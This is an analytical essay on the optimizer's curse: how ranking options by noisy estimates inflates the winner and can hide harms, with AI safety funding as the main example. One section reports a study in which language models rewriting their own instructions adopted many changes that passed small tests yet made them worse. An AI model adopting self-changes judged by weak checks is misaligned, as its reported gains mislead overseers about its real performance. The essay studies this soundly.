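# Overlooked harms in the best-looking intervention, and how far to check for them

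## The claim and the ideas it needs

People who fund projects, set policy or plan research often estimate how much good each of many options would do, then choose the one with the highest estimate. An option chosen this way usually does less good than estimated. The procedure may also favour options whose harmful effects nobody looked for, in which case the best-looking option could be worse than doing nothing.

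A funder might have one million dollars and ten proposals for AI safety projects, which aim to keep AI systems from doing serious damage. One project would train students, another would build tests for dangerous abilities, and a third would draft legislation. An analyst scores each for the good it would do per dollar. The scores run from 12 to 90, and the funder pays for the project that scored 90. Few funders work this formally. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, describes in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) putting numbers on things whenever possible and relying on them heavily, and knows of no other team that does so. But funders who go by gut feeling are still ranking proposals, and as the blogger titotal argues in *The best cause will disappoint you*, replacing calculated figures with intuition only adds another way for the ranking to be wrong.

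The claim about overlooked harm has three steps:

1. Estimates leave out some harmful pathways, that is, causal routes by which a project does damage. If nobody has investigated a pathway, the estimate in effect counts it as zero.
2. Leaving out a harm raises a project's estimate, and with it the project's rank.
3. So the top of the list holds more than its share of projects with harms left out.

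Suppose, for example, that two of the ten projects are identical. Each would do 80 points of good and 60 points of damage, say by drawing skilled people away from better work. The analyst notices the damage in the first project and scores it 20, but doesn't think to look for it in the second and scores that one 80. Because of this oversight, the second project ranks near the top of the list and the first near the bottom.

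The second step is arithmetic. The first is an empirical claim, and it can't be established just by showing that estimates are incomplete, because they omit benefits as well as harms. For instance, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compares several training programmes only by their benefits to technical safety research, which makes a broad programme look worse than it is. The third step also requires the omissions to differ between projects. If the analyst had missed 60 points of damage in all ten projects, every score would be too high but the ranking would still be correct.

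### Three readings

"Ranking favours hidden harm" can mean three things that people often run together, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

In the mildest version of the claim, the winner's estimate is too high, and the 90-point project delivers 60. The funder is disappointed but has still done some good, and may well have picked the best of the ten. Ordinary error in the estimates is enough to cause this. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and the case for it rests on mathematics and on comparisons of forecasts with results.

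Another reading is that evaluators checked the winner for harm less than they checked the other projects. This could be true even if the winner is harmless. Settling it requires records of what evaluators checked for each project, and the public record for AI safety funding is mostly anecdote. *Select examples of adverse selection*, written in 2023 by a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, describes several applications that sounded promising until somebody looked into them. In one, the fund's managers read the proposal closely and could not tell how it differed from research that makes AI systems more capable. In another, a second grantmaker warned of serious doubts about the project leader's competence in a sensitive field. In a case that points the other way, the grantmaker had started to look into worrying signs about an applicant, found that another funder had already paid, apparently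 without the same checks, and later concluded that none of the worries had come true. The grantmaker chose these cases partly because they bear on downside risk, so they can't be used to estimate how often a good first impression hides a harm. Most rejections at the fund happened because the expected results did not justify the cost.

The most important reading is that the winning option is more likely to be harmful than the others. It is also the hardest to test, because a direct test requires knowing the real effects of both the winning and losing options, and people rarely carry out the losing ones.

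The third reading doesn't follow from the other two either. A high score comes partly from overlooked harms and partly from real benefits, which can outweigh those harms. An overlooked harm of 60 points leaves a project with 50 points of benefit at a net loss of 10, but a project with 90 points of benefit still comes out 30 ahead. The winner could therefore be the most inflated and least examined project and still be the least likely to do net harm. Even if the third reading is true, it may not count much against the winner. If the leading project has a 10% chance of being harmful and the others have 5%, the funder has a reason to examine the leader more closely but, so far, little reason to reject it.

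### True values, estimates and priors

Distinguishing these readings requires a few statistical terms. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines the director of a government programme that tests two thousand health interventions in randomized trials. Each intervention has a true value, the effect it would really have. Neyman sets zero as "no harm or benefit" and spreads the true values evenly around it, so about half of the interventions are harmful. A trial gives an estimate, which is the true value plus some error. For example, an intervention with a true value of 0.7 might score 1.5 in one trial and 0.1 in the next. The trial is unbiased if the scores would average 0.7 over many repetitions.

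An intervention's sign is the sign of its true value, which is positive if the intervention is better than not acting and negative if it is worse. An evaluator who gives a score of 0.4 to an intervention worth −0.3 makes a sign error and recommends something harmful.

People usually assume that errors follow a bell curve, so small errors are common, large ones are rare, and estimates are too high as often as too low. The standard deviation measures the curve's width, and titotal uses one of 50 lives saved per million dollars. A project that would really save 120 lives per million dollars then gets an estimate between 70 and 170 about two times in three. An error of more than 100 in either direction occurs about once in twenty estimates, and an overestimate of more than 200 only about once in thirty thousand. How much to trust a very high estimate depends a good deal on whether large errors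 are really that rare.

A prior is what one believes about an option before seeing its estimate, and a posterior is what one believes afterwards. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates both with beer ratings. The site BeerAdvocate rated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average, which was then 3.66 out of 5. Under that formula, a beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97, and one with a hundred gets 4.88. The prior is 3.66 for both beers, but the posteriors differ because a hundred reviews are better evidence than three.

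With bell curves for both the true values and the errors, the same idea becomes a weighted average:

posterior = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior, where w = (spread of true values)² ÷ [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²]

In titotal's example, the true values have a standard deviation of 100 lives and the errors 50, so w is 0.8. With a prior of zero, an intervention with an estimate of 250 lives has a posterior of 200. GiveWell's rule for the remaining uncertainty gives a standard deviation of about 45 lives. An intervention with an estimate of 50 lives therefore has a posterior of 40 with a standard deviation of about 45, which means there is roughly a 19% chance of a sign error, where the intervention actually does harm.

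Everything here depends on the prior, and priors are hard to defend. GiveWell asks whether the starting point for a charity that treats children for intestinal worms should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity, or the average charity of any kind. Nobody has figures for these averages. When BeerAdvocate weakened its prior, little-known beers overtook the established favourites in its rankings.

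A further difficulty, which matters more for overlooked harm, is that a missing pathway is a different kind of mistake from a noisy measurement. Neyman, replying to a reader, imagines a study that measures an intervention's short-term effects perfectly and its long-term effects not at all, where the long-term effects average out to zero. The best guess at the true value is then the measured figure, with no pull toward the prior. Repeating the study would not help, because it would miss the long-term effects again. An unexamined harmful pathway is a gap of this kind, except that it can only lower the true value. The weighted average above corrects for noise, but we cannot assume that it also corrects for such gaps.

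### Crucial considerations

Some gaps hardly matter. A side effect that takes 5 points off an 80-point project doesn't change the decision. Other gaps involve what the philosopher Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls a crucial consideration, which is a fact or argument that would overturn a strategy's direction if taken into account. Bostrom's example is a hiker who is working out how much water to carry and adjusting the route by a degree or two, then finds that the compass magnet has come loose, so the heading may have nothing to do with north.

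A harmful pathway large enough to turn a project from good to bad overall is a crucial consideration. Crucial considerations can also count in a project's favour, and those for and against tend to alternate. Bostrom's example is funding nanotechnology. It promises better medicine and cleaner energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons, which is a reason not to. Someone will build it anyway, and it is better if responsible people get there first, which favours funding again. But the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only shorten the time left to prepare. However, serious preparation may begin only once a large project is under way, which is a reason to start early. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder and sees no clear reason to think it ends with the last consideration anyone has found.

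A funder who drops the leading project as soon as they find one serious harm in it may therefore have stopped the analysis too soon. Bostrom tentatively advises avoiding hasty and irrevocable steps, investing in more analysis, and assuming that a striking new argument should change expected values by less than it first seems to, because other such arguments keep turning up.

Bostrom also suggests why these reversals are more common in some kinds of work. Billions of people have tried to raise a family or build a career, and have learned fairly quickly what fails. Someone trying to improve the very long-run future has no such feedback. Judged by its effect on that future, even a secretary's work setting up a mailing list for a computer science department might make the world worse, by slightly speeding up AI.

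### How good are the odds?

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic, has come to a similar view about AI safety. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined project could expect 60/40 odds of doing good, or something closer to 51/49. Karnofsky said the odds were "worse than 51/49" because "we're always going to be prone to overestimate how robustly good our actions are." Karnofsky expects the figure to move toward "50+ε%", just above even, as people learn of more considerations. One example is that research on detecting deceptive AI systems might succeed and leave everyone too confident that the problem was solved.

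The remark is easy to overstate. Karnofsky was talking about effects on the whole long-run future, and said that bed nets against malaria would come out near 50/50 on the same test. Karnofsky thought 60/40 was more reasonable for narrower aims, and accepted that doubling all the work in the field at once would probably beat 51/49, since the luck of individual projects partly averages out. Karnofsky still recommends the field. (Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through marriage to one of its founders.) Wiblin added that most projects will probably make no difference, so the odds describe whether an effect, if there is one, would be good or bad. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) reduces this to a flat 49% chance that Karnofsky is making things worse, which is a firmer claim than anything in the transcript.

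Karnofsky is describing a prior. If the true values of projects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, odds of 60/40 put its centre at about 25, and odds of 51/49 put it at 2.5. For a typical project, a modest overlooked harm would be enough to decide whether its total value is positive or negative. But the prior applies equally to every project, and nothing in the interview suggests that ranking first makes a project's odds worse than the others'.

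The same post calls such mistakes "hidden failure". They can last because a project can have users, citations and funding while doing no good, or even doing harm, since all of those measure whether people have taken up the work. A safety project with a bad effect may keep all three, whereas a company with a bad product loses customers.

In January 2025 Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent futures containing suffering on an enormous scale. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* gives Clifton's reason, a growing conviction that "we are clueless about the sign" of such work, meaning whether it does more good than harm. This goes further than Karnofsky, who still thinks the odds are slightly favourable. The centre's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but its board and the rest of its staff had not.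 Clifton moved partly into funding animal welfare, but was not confident that this work escaped the same doubt. The new leaders, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that they were probably unaware of many important considerations, but decided to continue the mission.

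## What ranking does to the chance that the winner is harmful

Karnofsky and Clifton were judging typical projects, but the project a funder ranks first isn't typical. It came first partly on merit and partly because its estimate happened to be too high. The funder will therefore expect too much from it, though its merit still makes it a safer choice than the projects ranked below it. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, we can calculate how these two effects combine.

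### Why the winner disappoints

Smith and Winkler consider three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a funder who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With thirty options the gap grows to about 2, according to a textbook that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

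The curse holds even if the options differ in true value and the errors don't follow a bell curve. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. That estimate is unbiased, so on average it equals the best option's true value, which is at least as high as the true value of whatever the funder picked. On average, then, the winning estimate is at least as high as the winner's true value, and it is higher if errors sometimes change which option comes first.

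When the options really differ, luck decides the ranking less often and the winning estimate is less inflated, though the inflation shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original simulation. For three options with true values spaced 1.0 apart, the winning estimate is on average 0.54 too high, not 0.22. At a spacing of 2.0, it is 0.21 too high, not 0.05. The original paper was correct that the funder picks the best option 73% of the time at a spacing of 1.0 and 92% of the time at 2.0.

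A funder can be disappointed by the winner without having chosen badly. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the winner's true value is the sum of two parts: the amount by which it exceeds the best option's true value, and the amount the funder lost by not picking the best option. When all three options are worth zero, the funder loses nothing by the choice, so the whole 0.85 comes from the first part. At a spacing of 1.0, the funder picks the wrong option 27% of the time and loses at least one unit each time, so this loss accounts for more than half of the 0.54.

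The statistician Andrew Gelman, writing about the curse in 2026, also stresses that the optimizer's decisions aren't bad, but that it expects too much from them. In titotal's simulation of thirty interventions, the top estimate was typically too high by about 50 lives per million dollars, or roughly 25%. Yet the truly best intervention ranked first slightly more than half the time, and when it didn't, the top-ranked intervention was usually still among the best three.

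### From size to sign

An estimate can be much too high and still have the right sign. In titotal's simulation, where true values vary twice as much as errors, the intervention at the top of a list of thirty is harmful in only about one ranking in a thousand.

Other numbers give much less comfort. Call the mean of the prior m, the standard deviation (or spread) of the true values s, and the spread of the errors e. The posterior mean is the same weighted average of estimate and prior as before, with a weight of s² ÷ (s² + e²) on the estimate. The chance of harm also depends on the posterior spread:

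posterior spread = s × e ÷ √(s² + e²)

chance of harm = Φ(−posterior mean ÷ posterior spread)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is 16%.

Suppose a funder compares ten options. In this invented example, the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the funder's estimates also have a standard deviation of 1, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18.

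Half of the variation between estimates is noise, so a typical winning estimate of 2.18 gives a posterior mean of only 1.09, with a spread of 0.71, and a 6% chance that the intervention is harmful (a true value below zero). A reader who took 2.18 as the best guess, with a margin of error of 1, would put that chance at only 1.5%. Some lists produce a weaker winner, and averaged over all lists, the chance that the winner is harmful is 9%.

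If the errors instead have a spread of 3, the typical winning estimate rises to 4.87, more than twice as high as before. But only a tenth of the variation in the estimates now reflects real differences, so the posterior mean falls to 0.49. The chance of harm is about 30%, while the naive reader puts it at 5%.

The prior mean matters at least as much. If errors have a spread of 1 but the average option does one unit of harm, a typical winner has an estimate of 1.18, a posterior mean of 0.09 and a 45% chance of being harmful. The table adds a case that combines a bad average with noisy estimates. It also compares the winner with the runner-up, at the runner-up's typical estimate, and with an option the funder picks at random.

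| Prior mean | Error spread | Typical winning estimate | Winner's posterior mean | Chance of harm, naive reading | Chance of harm, winner | Chance of harm, runner-up | Chance of harm, random option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.5% | 6% | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 | 5% | 30% | 37% | 50% |
| −1 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.09 | 12% | 45% | 66% | 84% |
| −1 | 3 | 3.87 | −0.51 | 10% | 71% | 76% | 84% |

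In every case the winner is more likely to be harmful than the naive reading suggests. With a prior mean of zero, the winner's true chance of harm is Φ(−1.54 × s ÷ e), which rises toward 50% as the errors grow. But the naive figure never gets above about 6%, however large the errors are, because larger errors also produce higher winning estimates.

In every case, the winner is also less likely to be harmful than the runner-up or a random option. This holds whenever the options share the same prior and all the estimates are equally reliable. The posterior mean then rises with the estimate, while the posterior spread is the same for every option, so the chance of harm falls as the estimate rises. This can fail when some estimates are much noisier than others.

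Comparing more options increases the overestimate of the winner's value but makes the winner less likely to be harmful. With an error spread of 1 and a prior mean of 0, going from ten options to a hundred raises the average overestimate from 1.09 to 1.77 and lowers the typical winner's chance of harm from 6% to 0.6%. With an error spread of 3, the same increase in options lowers the chance of harm from 30% to 20%.

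A substantial chance of harm doesn't always mean that the funder should keep the money. A winner with a 30% chance of being harmful still has a posterior mean of 0.49, so on average funding it beats doing nothing. The funder does better by rejecting the whole list only in the last row of the table, where even the best of the ten, with an estimate of 3.87, does half a unit of damage on average.

### Sign errors in experiments

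Estimates from single experiments can also have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these Type S (sign) errors and calculate how often they occur among statistically significant results, which are those about two or more standard errors from zero. (A study's standard error is the standard deviation of its error.) Researchers tend to publish only significant results, so significance selects for large estimates much as a ranking does.

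Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 paper by Kanazawa on beauty and the sex of children, based on a sample of 2,972 people. Among the most attractive parents, 56% of first-born children were girls, compared with 48% in the other groups. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 and was statistically significant. But earlier research had found that factors such as race, the parents' ages and the season of birth shift the share of girls by 0.3 to 2 points. Gelman and Carlin expected the true effect of beauty to be well under 1 point.

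They then asked what would happen if someone repeated the study many times. With a standard error of 3.3, an estimate is significant only if it is above 6.5 or below −6.5, so every significant estimate is far from the truth. If the true difference is 1 point, a significant estimate has the wrong sign 19% of the time and is on average eight times too large. The sign is wrong about 40% of the time if the true difference is 0.3 points, and 46% of the time if it is 0.1 points. In that last case, a significant result gives almost no evidence about whether attractive parents have more girls or fewer.

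A significant result is much less likely to have the wrong sign when the true effect is larger. When a study has an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, the usual target in public health, a significant result has the wrong sign about once in a million times. According to Gelman and Carlin, sign errors become a serious problem only when the chance of detection drops below 10%, which happens when the true effect is smaller than about two thirds of a standard error.

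Their calculation takes one true effect as given, whereas the ranking calculation for the ten options averages over all the true values an option might have. In both, noise makes an estimate's sign wrong mainly when the true effect is small compared with the errors, so an option that does harm in this way usually does only a little. With an error spread of 1 and a prior mean of 0, a typical winner that turns out to be harmful does about 0.3 units of damage, when the funder was hoping for 2.18 units of good. Overlooked harms aren't limited in this way, because an evaluator can miss a large harm as completely as a small one.

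### Harmful changes that pass a test

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a case where it is easy to find out how the losing options would have done. Some AI systems improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions. In these experiments, a language model sees its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The system scores each version on a small set of test questions, sometimes only 16, and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every version, including the rejected ones, on 600 separate questions to closely approximate its true value.

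Most of the proposed changes were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

Hu and Tang calculate how a test of this kind treats a harmful change. If the test's error has a standard deviation of e, a change whose true value is −e passes when luck adds more than e to its score, which happens about 16% of the time. The error averages zero over all attempts but 1.53e over those that pass, so when the change passes, it appears on average to have a benefit of about half of e. Requiring a positive score therefore selects for luck even when there is only one candidate.

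In the main experiment, systems that always adopted the best-scoring improvement made 330 changes across four combinations of model and task. Every change had shown a gain on the test questions, but 102 of them (31%) made the system worse on 600 separate questions. Some of those 102 were probably ties, since 600 questions measure an effect only to within 1.5 to 2 points, but 49 changes did at least 1.8 points of damage. Using 256 test questions instead of 16 didn't reduce the share of harmful changes, which went from 28% to 33%, but the share of all changes that did at least 1.8 points of damage fell from 19% to 11%.

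This fits the pattern in the table. Changes that passed the test were harmful much less often than proposals in general, but far more often than their scores implied. MIPROv2, an existing tool for improving instructions, also overstated its gains. On a task of sorting messages from bank customers, with 16 test questions, it reported an average gain of 5 points for instructions that were actually 1.6 points worse than the originals.

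If most proposals are harmful, a pass mark of zero is too low. When errors are independent, Hu and Tang's best rule for a single decision is to accept an option only if its estimate exceeds −m × e² ÷ s². If the average option does one unit of harm and the errors have a spread of 1, the pass mark is 1, and the typical winner's estimate of 1.18 just exceeds it. With an error spread of 3, the pass mark is 9, and the typical winner's estimate of 3.87 falls far short. But the funder can't set the pass mark without knowing how good the average option is and how much options differ.

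### Shrinkage and the missing prior

That pass mark applies shrinkage, the standard remedy for the optimizer's curse. The posterior means in the table are shrunken estimates. Smith and Winkler call the approach "disciplined skepticism."

Shrinkage works because it gives the funder the posterior mean, which is the average true value of all the options that would receive the same estimate. If the prior is right and the errors are independent, that average doesn't depend on whether the option ranked first, because the other options' estimates contain no information about this one. When titotal applied shrinkage to ten thousand simulated rankings, the adjusted figure for the winner was too high about as often as it was too low.

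When estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage pulls them all toward the same point in the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. A funder who must fund one of the ten should therefore choose the same one with or without shrinkage. Berman and colleagues compared several correction methods on simulated experiments and found that the uncorrected averages were best for deciding which treatment to use. Corrections could help predict how well the chosen treatment would do, but no method was best for every purpose. Shrinkage matters to a funder who can also keep the money, because it changes how the winner's estimate compares with zero.

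That comparison depends heavily on the prior. In the ten-option example, lowering the prior mean from 0 to −1 raised the winner's chance of harm from 6% to 45%. A wrong guess about the spread of true values can also make the winner look safer than it is. Suppose that errors have a spread of 3 and true values a spread of 1, but the funder believes that true values also have a spread of 3. The shrunken estimate for the typical winner is then 2.43 instead of 0.49, and the chance of harm appears to be 13% instead of 30%. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that people usually err in this direction. Those who know little about a field choose a wide prior to reflect their ignorance, and a prior that is too wide shrinks the estimates too little.

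Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward." Christian Smith, who ran GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of two and a half years, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with plenty of records of its predictions and results, but philanthropists rarely have such records. Nobody has rigorously measured the effects of most programmes, and some causes are too new for anyone to have collected data.

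Smith also rejects the usual substitutes for data. One is to treat every possibility as equally likely, and Smith answers that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." Another is Karnofsky's suggestion to rely on an intuitive prior without writing it down as a formula. Smith replies that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and then do the calculation. If Karnofsky thinks a formal calculation would usually be unreasonable, Karnofsky's method is closer to ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

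To show how unreliable such numbers can be, Smith estimates the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer within Smith's lifetime. Smith first guesses 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Someone who ranks causes using many figures like these will probably find that some causes look promising only because of ignorance or error. Smith offers no formula to replace shrinkage, but advises distrusting models outside their tested range, using several different models to assess a choice, and funding things with observable results.

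One reply to Smith is that people who refuse to choose a prior still end up assuming one. Taking an estimate at face value gives the same answer as assuming an infinitely wide prior, which is how the naive column in the table arises, and that is a worse assumption than most people would make deliberately. Using several models does not remove the curse either. If a funder picks the option that looks good under the most models, that count is also an estimate, and the winner will have been lucky in some of them. In a later exchange with critics, Smith agreed that Bayesian methods are technically correct but argued that they suit only a limited range of real problems, because people can seldom quantify everything that matters.

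I think both sides are partly right about whether the winner is harmful. The mathematics shows that a funder should be less confident that it does good than the raw estimate suggests, but how much less depends mostly on whether the average project in the field does good or harm. Karnofsky and Clifton could not settle that question.

Some critics wanted GiveWell to model its uncertainty explicitly. One of them, Noah Haber, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results. Adam Salisbury, a researcher at GiveWell, replied that it mostly deals with the curse earlier, by adjusting the numbers that go into its models. For example, a deworming trial found that treated children earned 10% more per year as adults. Nobody has replicated that result, and it seems too large given the modest effects on schooling, so GiveWell cuts it by 87%. It cuts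 the measured effect of vitamin A supplements by 26% and takes the effect of seasonal malaria medicine more or less as reported, because the evidence is better. Salisbury argues that people have sounder intuitions about whether a rise in income is plausible than about whether a cost-effectiveness figure is.

titotal isn't fully convinced, because GiveWell seems to assess each programme separately and make no allowance for its own selection among them. In principle GiveWell doesn't need one. If the adjusted inputs really are good posteriors, the programme that comes first needs no further correction. What matters is whether 87% is about the right cut, and Salisbury says that GiveWell doesn't know, because it never observes the true effect. Salisbury also concedes that adjusting the inputs can't help if the model itself has the wrong structure.

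Hu and Tang took their priors from pilot runs with the same models and tasks, so they could check them against the results. With 16 test questions, the priors implied that changes adopted in the first round would look 9.0 points better than they were, and the actual average was 9.1. The priors were less accurate for single tasks, such as the bank messages, where they implied 7.0 points and the result was 12.9. A rule that used these priors to decide which changes to accept ended up 2.1 points behind adopting the best scorer, though that difference could be due to chance. The rule did worst on mathematics problems, where the prior came from a single pilot run.

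New test data helped more than a better correction of the existing scores. With 16 test questions, the systems overstated their total progress by 10.8 points on average. Shrinkage based on the systems' own scores reduced this to 0.7, but the typical error for a single run was still 10.7 points. Hu and Tang then scored only the original and current instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points, with about a tenth as much testing as before.

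### Safeguards that leave the curse in place

A fresh test like this requires someone to try the chosen option and measure the result. Analysts who can't do that often use a statistical model to predict the result instead. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers from the past decade of the journal *Management Science* that report gains from a policy learned from data. All but two relied on predictions of what would have happened under decisions nobody had taken.

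Many of the papers gave no justification for this. Others offered one or more of four safeguards:

- The model predicts new data accurately and gives stable results.
- The original data come from random assignment.
- The model is flexible enough to represent the true relationships.
- The analysts split the data, using one part to choose the policy and another to evaluate it.

Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which all four safeguards hold and the false gain can still be arbitrarily large. The four include splitting the data, which looks like the strongest because luck in one half doesn't make an option more likely to be lucky in the other.

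Splitting the data in half removes noise but not bias. A model with few records of some kind of case pulls its prediction toward a standard value, so a bad decision can look like an ordinary one. A policy that searches for the best predictions will tend to find such mistakes. A second model, built the same way from the other half, is likely to repeat them.

Bastani and colleagues tested this by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities, where the goal is for more of them to find work. They built the simulation so that no policy could do better than random assignment. The standard method still produced an estimated gain in employment of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

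That doesn't show that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the researchers behind one of the matching algorithms produced new estimates without a predictive model, and these did establish gains. This method needs data from random assignment. It uses only the actual outcomes of people who were randomly assigned to the city the policy would have chosen for them.

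Splitting the data works when a funder compares a few treatments by their average results in a randomized trial, because those averages are unbiased. But most estimates for AI safety projects, or for anything else with distant effects, are closer to model predictions than to trial averages.

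## When the highest estimates are the least reliable

Lists of interventions often mix trial averages with model predictions. A funder may have to compare a training programme that has run for years with an untried plan for a treaty, and the estimate for the treaty could easily be several times less reliable. When reliability varies like this, the option with the highest estimate is no longer necessarily the one least likely to do harm.

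Suppose again that true values have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A well-studied option has an estimate of 2 with an error spread of 0.5, and a speculative option has an estimate of 4 with an error spread of 3. The speculative option ranks higher on the raw estimates. But its estimate gets a weight of only 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the well-studied option, so its posterior mean is 0.4 and the well-studied option's is 1.6. The speculative option has a 34% chance of being harmful, compared with about 1 in 6,000 for the well-studied one. The speculative estimate would have to be 16 to match the well-studied option's posterior mean, and 34 to match its chance of harm.

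High scores come mostly from unreliable estimates. About 10% of speculative options score above 4, but only about 1 in 6,000 well-studied ones do. In a list with equal numbers of both, nearly all the options scoring above 4 are speculative.

A funder who knows the error spreads can correct for this with shrinkage, which now changes the ranking as well as the numbers. The correction is harder if the funder can't tell which estimates are speculative. For that case, the table shows the true value to expect from a given estimate when half the list is speculative and half is well-studied.

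| Estimate | Share that are speculative | Average true value | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 | 18% |
| 2 | 59% | 0.78 | 25% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.60 | 26% |

An option with an estimate of 2 is better on average than one with an estimate of 4, and less likely to be harmful. Above 4, almost every option is speculative, so higher estimates again indicate better options on average, but the average doesn't return to 0.78 until the estimate is nearly 8.

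### Top performers who aren't the best

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied the same problem in people and firms. In their model, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success feeds on itself, as when a popular song gets more airplay. Merit varies little, but the strength of this feedback varies a lot, and people judging the results can't see how strong it is. Extreme success is then mainly a sign of strong feedback, which magnifies early luck. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that, as a result, the "second best" performers have the highest expected merit and the highest expected future performance.

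A higher score is always better news only if raising the score never weakens the evidence that an option is good rather than bad. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio condition. Suppose two options are worth 0 and 1, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The better option is then 4.5 times as likely as the worse one to score 2, and 33 times as likely to score 4. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed t-distribution with one degree of freedom, half of them lie between −1 and 1, but about 3% are above 10. The better option is then 2.5 times as likely as the worse one to score 2, but only 1.7 times as likely to score 4 and 1.2 times as likely to score 10. Denrell and Liu note in a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, that errors with very heavy tails break the condition.

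Liu and Tsay illustrate the 2012 model with a separate analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged a position between 40 and 45 with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next position. Chart position is a poor measure of talent, but the comparison shows that the biggest successes can be worse predictors of later success than slightly smaller ones.

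Higher scores sometimes indicate lower quality, but the highest scorers aren't always the ones to distrust. In the later paper, Denrell and Liu found that the average ratings of action and adventure films rise with ticket sales, then fall, then rise again among the biggest hits. Dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas, show no dip. Liu and Tsay surveyed academics about papers in management and psychology and also found a dip among papers with moderately high citation counts, mainly in management.

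The later paper also limits the 2012 result, which holds only when the strength of the feedback is unknown. Someone who already knows that an industry has strong feedback learns nothing about that feedback from an extreme success. Similarly, a funder who already knows how reliable each estimate is would learn nothing about its reliability from how high it is.

The problem extends to choosing whose estimates to trust. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, show that correctly predicting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgment. An analyst who got one such prediction right may simply tend to make extreme predictions.

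### When more selection makes things worse

Funders often select in rounds, cutting a long list to a short one and then to a single grant. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated repeated selection among 50 firms. Half had a skill of 1 and half had a skill of 0. Each firm's performance was its skill plus a luck term that was set once and never changed. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%.

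When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When it followed a t-distribution, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly the original 50%, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

The decline happens because, after many rounds, a larger share of the skilled firms are near the cut-off. Unskilled firms with ordinary luck were eliminated early, so the remaining ones are extremely lucky and far above the cut-off. Skill protected many moderately lucky firms in the early rounds, but the cut-off has now reached them. Denrell and colleagues describe this with the hazard function, which measures how likely luck is to be just at a given level, among all cases where it is at least that high. At a cut-off of c, unskilled firms leave at the hazard rate for c and skilled firms at the rate for c − 1, because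 skill makes up the other unit. If the hazard rate always rises, as it does for a bell curve, unskilled firms leave faster and selection keeps favouring skill, but if it eventually falls, skilled firms end up leaving faster.

They also prove that, as the cut-off rises, the share of skilled firms returns to its starting point exactly when luck is "long-tailed", meaning that luck above an enormous threshold almost certainly exceeds it by at least one more unit. With Laplace-distributed luck, which has heavier tails than a bell curve but isn't long-tailed, the share levels off.

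The share of skilled firms declines only if the cut-off rises and luck lasts from one period to the next. When every firm above a fixed pass mark survives, the share never falls. When firms drew new luck every period, selection kept improving the population even with t-distributed luck, because each round was a separate test. When luck partly lasted and the worst 35% of firms left each period, the share eventually declined if firms kept 90% of their performance from the previous period, but levelled off if they kept 80%.

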